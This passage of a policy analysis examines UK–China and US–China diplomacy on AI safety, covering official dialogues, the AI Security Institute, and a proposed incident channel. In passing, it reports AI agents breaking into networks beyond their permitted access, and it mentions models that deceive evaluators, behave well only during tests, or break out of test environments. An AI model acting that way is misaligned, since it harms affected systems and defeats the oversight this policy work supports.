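Burnham's plan for a Manchester compact gives such a channel a clearer purpose. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control, but needs both Washington and Beijing on board. Few people know what form the compact will take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. It says Burnham will probably avoid any major move when he takes over the presidency in Miami, and will start private talks aimed at an agreement a year later. If some of those talks are with Chinese officials, Britain will have a separate channel with China, even if it doesn't call it one.

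Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes a growing recognition among middle powers (influential states below the rank of the United States and China) that they need to cooperate, and argues that Britain should help them. Britain could do this and run a separate channel with China, but the same few diplomats and technical experts would have to do much of the work on both. Some middle powers might also wonder whose side Britain was on if it settled points with Beijing first.

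Chinese proposals are broader and vaguer than Singer's. Liu, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, draws on a discussion there with Cooper in *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*, and argues that the two countries' combined strengths can advance safety, inclusion and prosperity. *Ambassador urges UK to work with China on science, technology* (Xing, 2025) reports that China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, urged exchanges on AI in May 2025 "without overstretching the concept of national security". In June 2026, Wang Yi similarly asked Cooper for fair treatment of Chinese companies and for Britain to draw its security boundaries reasonably.

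The two sides therefore want somewhat different things. Singer liked AI safety because officials could discuss it apart from the rest of a difficult relationship, whereas Chinese officials seem to hope that working together on AI will help the two countries cooperate on other things. There is no public evidence that Beijing has made safety talks depend on better treatment for its companies, but British officials should still expect their treatment to come up.

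### What Britain would bring

The AI Security Institute is Britain's main asset. Singer described it in 2024 as the blueprint for a growing network of similar institutes in other countries. In September 2026 the foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that the institute worked "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading laboratories (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In November Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries, without saying whether he included China. The institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit.

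In July 2026 it also compared Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, with frontier models on cyber tasks. Because anyone can download and test such models, British officials can draw on their own work when they discuss them with Beijing, without needing Chinese permission or American secrets.

Chinese officials would presumably also like to know what the institute has learned about unreleased American models through its closeness to American companies. Telling them would risk the access that the White House interrupted in 2026, so Britain could offer its skill in testing but few of its results about American systems.

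Britain can more easily use its record as a convener. Chinese leaders repeatedly praise the Bletchley summit, according to Singer, and it also led to less public contacts. Catherine West, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in March 2025 that British officials had kept in regular touch with Chinese officials on AI safety since China sent a vice-minister to Bletchley. Her answer is in *China* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

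Unofficial meetings have continued in both countries, which shows that Chinese experts will come to London and that British experts are welcome in Beijing. In January 2025, Lord Clement-Jones led a British delegation to Beijing for a roundtable on AI safety hosted by Tsinghua University (2025). A year later, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, and a Chinese university held two days of talks on ransomware and cross-border cybercrime, described in Peking University's *UK–China Think Tank Dialogue on Cybersecurity 2026 Was Successfully Held* (2026). IDAIS then held its fifth meeting in London, where Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang were among those who signed a declaration and discussed how to prevent AI-enabled attacks from harming whole societies, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*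 (2026).

Supporters also argue that Britain's rivalry with China is less intense than America's. Before Bletchley, RUSI's *China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse* made the related point that AI industries are so entangled that Britain should seek common ground with countries that do not share its values. The supporters' argument has some force, because Britain is not racing China for first place in AI, and the chip restrictions that Chinese diplomats complain about are American.

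The difference is much smaller in cybersecurity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in autumn 2026 that China was highly likely to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. On 4 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Britain of using old complaints about cyberattacks to suppress China's AI development. She added that this would damage Britain's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety, as Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026) reports. Beijing evidently knows how much Britain values that credibility. But Britain can hardly stop publishing warnings about Chinese hacking to make talks easier.

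### The official talks that already exist

Britain and China already have an official dialogue on AI, although few people discussing a separate channel mention it. Sun Xiaobo, who runs the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office chaired it in Beijing on 20 May 2025. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Chinese officials from the economic planning agency, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, and British officials from the technology and business departments and the Cabinet Office. It does not mention the AI Security Institute, though the institute's staff could have attended as part of the technology department.

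The choice of Sun suggests that Beijing sees AI partly as a security question. The published results focus much less on security. The two sides supported further exchanges and "practical cooperation", promised to coordinate on global AI governance, and agreed to help developing countries build capacity. They also backed the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. The Chinese summary refers to the "sound, safe, and orderly development" of AI but does not mention loss of control, testing or incidents, though officials may have said more in private.

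A second round may have taken place exactly a year later. *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (MLex, 2026), a regulatory news service's summary of an official statement, reports a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026. The chairs and departments are the same as in 2025, so MLex may have issued an old statement under a new date. But the summary says the meeting was on a Wednesday, which is correct for 2026. The 2025 meeting was on a Tuesday, according to a Chinese state broadcaster's report, *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (Sun, 2025). Neither government is known to have published a separate account of a 2026 round, so it is safest to count one confirmed meeting and one possible one.

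The dialogue has had a low profile even in Westminster. Parallel Parliament's *UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue* (2025) records that in January 2025 a peer asked what agreements with China on AI governance were under discussion, and the minister, Lord Livermore, had no answer. His follow-up letter, UK Parliament's *FST letter on AI governance*, cites the institute's links with its foreign equivalents and its 2024 agreement with the American one. That June the government presented its audit of relations with China, which called for new dialogues on subjects such as climate, development, health, science and trade. The passage, on the parliamentary website Westminster Brief, does not mention AI, though the two governments had held their AI dialogue weeks earlier.

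Starmer's visit to Beijing in January 2026 was an obvious opportunity to raise the dialogue's standing, but Downing Street's published accounts do not mention AI. The UK government's *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026) reports that Starmer and Xi committed to a "consistent, long-term, and strategic partnership", and that Starmer spoke of new opportunities for the nearly 60 businesses and cultural organisations travelling with him. The next day's account, the UK government's *PM meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang* (2026), covers economic talks and a partnership on services, and gives climate change as its example of a global challenge. Both are short texts about a visit centred on trade, and AI safety may have been discussed privately, but its omission suggests that Downing Street did not think the subject worth announcing.

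AI had become more prominent by June, when Cooper made a three-day trip to China and India. *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* (2026) lists it with the Strait of Hormuz and the war in Ukraine among the main subjects of her visit. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of her talks with Wang, *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), says she offered deeper cooperation on AI, trade, finance, energy and climate change. London presented AI mainly as a security problem, while Beijing presented it as a field for cooperation. Neither government announced a new AI channel, and there was no public sign of one by early December.

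### The Cyber Dialogue and the rows around it

Nine days before Starmer met Xi, Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026) reported that Britain and China had set up a forum for their security officials called the Cyber Dialogue. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said it would improve communication, let officials discuss deterrence in private and help prevent escalation. Computer Weekly's *UK and China reach out across cyber no-man's land* adds that the forum would give senior officials a direct line for discussing incidents as they happened.

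Nobody has publicly said that the forum covers AI, but it may be the most useful British arrangement for an AI emergency, because a runaway agent can look like a foreign hacker. Michael Bell, who runs a security company, told Computer Weekly that without a channel one side could mistake the other's response to an incident for aggression.

The British line also has limits. The British government declined to comment on whether it exists, and the officials who described it did not expect Chinese attacks on British targets to end. Bell recalled that a similar arrangement between Washington and Beijing in 2015 worked only for a time. There is no public record of the British line being used, so its value in a crisis is unknown.

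Domestic anger about spying could weaken any such contact. In December 2025 the Liberal Democrat spokesman, Calum Miller, reminded the Commons that the security minister had just described sustained Chinese efforts to infiltrate Parliament, and challenged ministers over China's plans for a very large embassy in London. Cooper told another MP in the same exchange that Britain had to protect itself and still engage with China on trade and climate change, according to Westminster Brief's *China*. That month Britain imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over cyberattacks on more than 80 targets. In May 2026 the Foreign Office summoned the Chinese ambassador, according to Parallel Parliament's *China* (2026).

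These disputes did not stop the two governments from meeting. News of the Cyber Dialogue came a month after the sanctions, and Cooper was in Beijing less than four weeks after the Foreign Office announced the summons. Officials appear to have kept their contacts going partly by saying little about them. That protects the talks from passing criticism in Parliament, but it also means few people would defend them publicly if a serious spying case emerged.

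### What the channel could carry

The risks of talking to China depend heavily on what Britain hands over. Some material is already public, and some belongs to other people.

| Material | Example | Whose consent Britain would need |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Proposed international testing standards | Nobody's |
| Unpublished methods | A way to catch a model that behaves well only during tests | That of any partner who helped to develop it |
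| Notice of an incident | An AI-assisted attack on a public body | That of any ally or company that supplied the evidence |
| Findings about a public Chinese model | A weakness in an open-weight model | Nobody's, if Britain did the tests alone |
| Findings about an unreleased American model | Its performance in a cyber test | The developer's and, in practice, Washington's |

The public material offers enough for several useful meetings. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the framework is only guidance. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no independent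 evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. Burnham wants independent experts to check how developers manage risk. Britain and China could compare how they test a model that may be deceiving the tester, and who they trust to run the tests.

Britain could borrow suggestions from an Oxford study, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. It recommends that unofficial talks take up new approaches to safety where American and Chinese views may already overlap. It also recommends that industry groups include Chinese companies or open a separate track with them, particularly on content provenance (showing where a piece of content came from). Provenance is only distantly related to loss of control, but working on it would let people practise cooperating at little risk.

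Singer's warning applies more strongly to unpublished methods. A technique for drawing out a model's hidden abilities can help the model's developer improve it as well as make it safer. British experts would have to judge each technique separately, and they would sometimes get it wrong.

An incident notice could be very short, covering which systems were under attack, whether the attack was continuing, and whether the sender thought it was an accident. In November 2026, an attack made with the help of AI tools disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Associated Press reported that the authorities had not yet established who was responsible. If the evidence had pointed to a system running in China, London would have needed a quick way to ask about it.

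China would have less reason to call Britain. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese network, the US could reach the company responsible, but Britain probably could not. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent has said that the new US–China dialogue could cover protocols for uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Singer proposed a similar agenda for Britain in 2024, when the US–China talks had lapsed. A British channel would now be most useful for events that directly affect Britain, and as a backup if the US and China stop talking again.

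Secrecy law would restrain individuals more than the government. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials to disclose damaging information about security, defence or international relations without authority. Ministers can authorise an agreed notice to Beijing, but an expert who improvised an answer could break the law, so technical meetings would need careful briefing and might be rather stiff.

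Allied intelligence limits what the government itself can share with China. By long-standing practice, the country that supplies intelligence decides who else may see it, so Britain could not pass American material to China without American permission. Much of what Britain knows about AI-enabled attacks probably comes from allies. The Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned jointly in 2026 that such attacks could overwhelm government and business defences within months. That September, Burnham also announced a partnership with Washington to defend critical infrastructure with AI, according to *Andy Burnhamas* in Lithuania's Kauno diena. Each of these arrangements gives Britain more information that it cannot freely share.

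Sharing findings about Chinese open-weight models is an exception worth trying. If the institute found that one of them gave hackers unusual help, it could tell the developer or the Chinese government before publishing, as security researchers routinely do when they find a flaw in software. The warning would have to come early to be of much use because, as the Bletchley roundtable noted, open models are difficult to withdraw. Ideally the institute would test a model before its release, but that would require a Chinese company to give an unreleased model to a foreign government, and none is publicly known to have offered.

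## The case for leaving the matter to Washington and Beijing

In May 2026 a Fox News interviewer asked Trump whether he and Xi had agreed on any guardrails for AI. Trump answered that other nations were in the field, "but mostly it is the two of us", according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. He was talking about a race he expected to win, but some people in Beijing reach a similar conclusion about safety. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, argued the same week that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to move other countries towards effective governance.

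The argument is that a promise about frontier AI is worth little unless the government making it can make its own developers comply. Washington could, with new legislation, forbid an American company to release a dangerous model, and Beijing could do the same to a Chinese one. Britain would have to persuade one of them to act, as it would with the safety framework Singer proposed. A similar argument applies to a military crisis, because the forces most likely to misread each other's systems are American and Chinese.

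A harsher version of the argument is that third parties get in the way, though neither Trump nor CICIR went that far. An official in Beijing who hears one account of an incident from Washington and another from London has to work out which to believe, and may have little time. In slower negotiations, Chinese diplomats who fail to get something from the Americans could try the British. American officials might also share less about their own models if a third government could pass the information on. These worries are reasonable. There is no public example of another country disrupting US–China talks on AI, but there have been very few such talks.

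### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, south of San Francisco, in November 2023, later in the same month as the Bletchley summit. The Los Angeles Times calls their discussion the first high-level US–China talks on the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed to believe that the two governments needed an emergency line for AI, and the leaders authorised a round of talks between officials. The idea of an incident channel therefore predates the agreement to set one up by almost three years.

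American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. According to Geopolitechs, the make-up of the delegations suggests that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing treated AI as one more subject that could steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had done.

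The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Their public summary gave no details, but Geopolitechs suspects that they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese side protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. China also wanted the UN to play the central role in setting global rules. The Americans did not endorse this, and preferred to talk of building "global consensus" rather than of rules or standards.

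After the meeting, the Americans called it "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the two governments issued no joint statement and announced no joint project. Two years later, four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account. They said the large American delegation had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed its fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The newspaper does not name the four, who may well have been American, so Chinese delegates might remember the day differently.

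Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has offered two explanations for the disappointment. The first is that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The second is that China's leaders cared less than Americans did about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. They were more interested in using AI in factories and services, so loss of control seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was so uninterested or so unaware of the risks. He thinks it has fallen behind because its laboratories lack computing power.

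Which explanation is right matters for later talks. If Chinese officials found the danger abstract in 2024, the runaway agents of 2026 should have made it more concrete, but new incidents would not reassure them if they saw a trap. Both explanations are probably partly true, since Chinese experts now write readily about loss of control but still object to reviews that Washington designs alone.

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Lima. The White House said the two sides had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two leaders formally confirmed that AI must not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

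The Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Software could still analyse radar data, sort intelligence or draft options for a commander, as long as a person makes the decision. The wording does not cover conventional weapons, bind any other nuclear power or give either side a way to check on the other. Both governments probably gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither is likely to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

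Even so, Lima is the best evidence for leaving the matter to the two powers. They needed no host or mediator, and they reached an understanding on the most dangerous use of the technology within a year of first discussing it. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". It is less clear whether the Geneva dialogue helped. The newsletter on Chinese experts credits it with producing the agreement, while the Los Angeles Times presents the agreement as reached despite the distrust.

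### The lapse, and what ended it

After the 2024 election, Sullivan told Trump's incoming team that they should keep the dialogue going. He found their view of AI "far more laissez-faire" and thought they had little interest. The two governments continued to argue about AI in 2025, mainly over chips and access to computing power. They held no formal talks on its risks.

A single election was enough to stop the US–China talks, which weakens the case for leaving everything to the two powers. British and Chinese officials held their own AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2025, while the US–China talks were lapsed, though its published results were thin.

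American interest returned in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model that could break into government databases, banks and hospital systems, and that Anthropic kept out of general release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions, before Trump's trip to China, about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" at the summit and had not yet decided how formal the channel should be.

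Mythos explains Washington's change of mind better than Beijing's, because influential Chinese figures were asking for a dialogue before the model appeared. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for a revival of official talks, and in February Fu Ying used the Munich Security Conference to urge cooperation on catastrophic risks. The model did make an impression in China. CICIR cited it as a reason to manage AI risks together, and Remler said that many Chinese technologists admired it "to the point of despair".

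American support for reviving the talks was narrow. As Trump set out for Beijing, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that "almost no" American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while competing, but added that he wanted some.

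He visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Bessent said in a television interview that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. He later counted the planned talks among the three most important results of the trip. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed in a two-sentence statement that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, but it gave no agenda (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then.

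Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they did not start until September. Quartz (2026), drawing on a Reuters report with five anonymous sources, described the preparations in July. Bessent would lead the American delegation, and Chinese officials would spend about a month deciding which ministries to send. The Chinese officials wanted the talks to be technical rather than political. Triolo, the technology consultant, expected a first meeting to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

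Bessent probably got the job because he already ran the trade negotiations. The two governments had swapped positions since Geneva, where Washington sent specialists in technology and security and Beijing put diplomats in charge. Now Beijing was asking for technical talks and Washington had picked its Treasury secretary. Unlike most AI specialists, Bessent is senior enough to reach both presidents. But his delegation spends most of its time on tariffs, so AI risks being left until the end of trade talks.

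That is roughly what happened at the first meeting. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, held economic talks in New York with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Despite its headline, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI only in its final sentence and does not report what the delegations discussed. The commerce ministry's "first dialogue" on AI, which Global Times reported four days later, was the first only within the trade consultations, since the Geneva talks came earlier.

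### What the two governments announced in September

Before his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House on 24 September that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). According to the Chinese summary of the talks, Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (cited in Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

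The White House published its account of the results late on Friday 25 September, and China's foreign ministry published an eight-point consensus the next day. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the American text, and the Indian newspaper Mint describes the Chinese one. The two texts cover AI as follows.

| Clause | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
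|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI) | "Artificial intelligence"; the ministry "respects" the American wording |
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | A dialogue on AI |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | To discuss risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

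The two texts are nearly identical in substance. Both governments committed to talk and to set up a channel, and neither promised to restrain a developer, share a test result or change a law. The phrase "next exchange" makes sense only if the New York meeting counted as the previous one. Press accounts of the texts mention neither a threshold for using the channel nor non-state groups, which Bessent had put at the centre of the plan in May. The word "benefits" is probably there to suit both sides, since it lets Washington show that the talks won't only be about limits and gives Chinese officials an opening to ask for chips.

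Separately from the AI safety channel, the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It is not clear which of the two lines an officer would use if an AI system on a ship or aircraft caused a scare.

The two governments did not quite agree on what to call the technology. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" calling it super intelligence, and the White House presented the new term as settled between the two leaders. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson politely avoided endorsing the term, saying only that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American side's wording. The spokesperson kept using "artificial intelligence" and suggested that all parties could discuss the question and seek consensus.

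The quarrel has little practical effect for now, since the Trump administration uses SI to mean AI in general. It could matter if officials start defining which incidents the channel covers. Superintelligence ordinarily means a system far more capable than people, so an official who took the term literally might exclude a crude but destructive agent. The more useful lesson is that the Chinese text is worth checking when an American official reports that Xi agreed to something.

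### From Bessent's speech to the Miami summit

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Besides exchanging testing methods, he expected the two governments to compare ways of keeping AI subject to human judgment. He warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide. Sputnik reports that he described the alert channel as something the two countries were still establishing, more than six weeks after they had agreed to it.

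Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour and kept talking over an unplanned lunch, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The tone was warm, even though new American limits on chips had come out three days earlier. In the Chinese account, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI and drug control, and an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

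Trump told reporters that he and Xi thought some guardrails, "at least on a minimal basis", would be positive. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he added that competition between the two countries would not affect this.

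If both sides meant it, the understanding would go well beyond Lima, because it would cover conventional war. The evidence is weak, however. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to human control of AI in general and mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, another Czech report. That article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to confirm each strike, which are very different amounts of human control.

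Bessent spoke of "any" military decision and then only of "major" operations, so his words support both a wide and a narrow reading. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. At Lima, the White House had at least put a sentence in writing. Until Beijing puts the wider claim in writing, it is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

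It is uncertain whether the exchange promised for November took place. No report of a separate session of the dialogue had appeared by 4 December. The governments may count the leaders' talk in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue and he sat beside Trump when it opened. Officials may also have met in private, but this seems less likely because China's commerce ministry usually announces such meetings quickly. It disclosed the New York exchange on AI within days, and on 25 November it announced that a working group on farm trade had met in Beijing that Monday and Tuesday, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

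The farm group belongs to the Board of Trade, which the two presidents agreed to create at the May summit that also produced the AI dialogue. By the end of November, the board had held its inaugural meeting by video, and one of its working groups had met for two days. By then, the AI dialogue had consisted of one exchange on the margins of trade talks and, probably, one conversation between leaders. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might start with farm trade because it is easier than AI and could build trust. That is plausible, but it also suggests that talks on AI will come later.

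Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government has published an AI agenda for it. Trade will probably take up much of the time, since the two countries' truce expires on 10 January and they have not set a date for the tariff cuts they agreed in September. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned against "excessive illusions" about what summits can change, The Straits Times reports. A date for a proper session of the dialogue, with named officials on each side, would be a modest result, but more than the two governments have announced.

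### How the incident channel might work

The channel exists, but almost all the other information about it is suggestion. The Brazilian magazine Veja reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides were due to define the details within days (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*), but none had become public by early December. The most concrete ideas come from the American experts VOA interviewed that autumn.

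If an AI agent built by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, American officials may first learn of it when Beijing calls, unless the US has the domestic reporting rule that Triolo recommends. A company has reasons to delay reporting, including lawsuits and its share price, so a voluntary rule would probably fail in the worst cases.

The government then has to decide whether the event is serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

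If the Hugging Face break-in had hit a Chinese platform, it would have met Triolo's test at once, but it might not have met Chan's, because an intrusion into a site for sharing models does not obviously cause serious harm. A low threshold like Triolo's gives warning before anyone knows how bad the damage is, though it could also produce too many trivial notices and expose every embarrassing failure at an American or Chinese laboratory. Under a higher threshold like Chan's, notice comes only after the damage has been done, when the other side may already have decided that it was under attack. The lower threshold looks better for preventing a misunderstanding, perhaps with a short form of notice for minor cases.

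Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is sensible, but officials often won't know the cause of an incident in the first hours. A government that had ordered an attack would hardly report it, so the channel would be most useful for accidents and for attacks by criminals whom neither government controls. Sisson also thinks the two leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

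Writing and understanding the notices takes technical knowledge. The technical staff Triolo has in mind could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Of the existing institutions, the American one has little money and the Chinese one has no regulatory powers. A duty officer at the foreign ministry could pass on a message from either institution, but could not tell whether a log file showed a runaway agent or a skilled hacker.

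Triolo adds that the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A notice shows what the sender could detect, and sometimes what its companies are building. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has proposed that the two countries run joint or parallel exercises on AI emergencies, which could help officials learn how much they need to disclose by practising on an invented incident.

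The experts VOA quotes have low expectations. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though talks could still help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees those risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. That conversation needs no threshold or new staff, so the governments could hold it straight away.

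### The countries outside the room

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers and must include the poorer countries of the Global South. Her objection applies to more than who takes part.

An American–Chinese alert system, as Triolo describes it, would respond to incidents in either country, so the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health portal would not have triggered it. Australia, a close American ally, could expect to hear from Washington by other means, but Kenya or Brazil might not. A rule on misuse could also harm other countries. Quartz reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, while the US was considering limits on its own companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. If the two governments restricted downloads to keep powerful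 models from terrorists, universities and small firms elsewhere would lose tools they rely on, without having had a say.

Another risk is that the two powers settle for what suits them. Each might accept a high threshold for notices because it spares its own companies embarrassment, and everyone else would then be left with that standard even though a lower one would serve them better.

Supporters of the bilateral route reply that any agreement has to start with the United States and China. Rules written by Britain, India and the EU would not stop an American or Chinese laboratory from releasing a dangerous model, and a deal between two countries can later extend to others, as Sun Chenghao hopes the Lima understanding will. In a small example from Shenzhen, Trump and Xi went from their own meeting to one with Vladimir Putin, and the three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must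 never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Putin said afterwards that they broadly agreed on the need to watch some uses of AI for security threats. The talks had expanded only to another nuclear power, though, and not to the countries Cai has in mind.

The reply is convincing about who must take part, but less so as a reason for others to wait. The two governments have so far agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, talks that have barely taken place and a telephone line with no instructions for its use. Other countries could reasonably ask for something in the meantime, such as a rule that whichever government learns of a serious incident also warns any third country it affects. Neither government has publicly offered such a rule.

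## The sceptics' case and the obstacles to talks about AI

Bill Drexel doubted in 2023 that the Bletchley summit had brought the United States and China any closer, partly because of what American diplomats had told him. They had tried to keep shared problems, such as climate change, space debris and biological risks, apart from the wider rivalry. Henshall reports Drexel as saying they found that China "chronically subordinates" such problems to its manoeuvring against the United States. Drexel called this the American perception, and Chinese diplomats would presumably describe it differently. But if it is even partly right, AI safety would be hard to separate from the rivalry, because the two countries compete over AI harder than over almost anything else.

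Sceptics can raise further objections. Talks take up the time of the few officials senior enough to reach both presidents, while developers in both countries carry on building. They also give away information, since an American who asks about one kind of cyberattack and not another shows what worries the US government, and perhaps what its agencies can detect. Chinese negotiators may also plead that their country is behind and ask for concessions, most obviously on chips. They have sought concessions this way before. The Los Angeles Times cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration, both of which led to agreements that the US government now thinks put American companies at a disadvantage.

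The sceptics' hardest argument to answer is that China might cheat undetected. If both governments promised to stop their developers from training a certain kind of model, an American breach would probably come out through employees, journalists, Congress or the courts. A Chinese breach might not, so the promise would mainly bind the United States. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that some Americans wonder whether China's stated focus on practical uses of AI is cover for a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Most insiders think China means what it says, but a binding agreement would still need some way to rule out such a programme.

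Beijing is distrustful too. Jake Sullivan said that Chinese officials see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability, and American leaders have since given them more reason to. Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would put American values into AI models and "roll those out to the world", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that he asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Americans propose limits to stay ahead.

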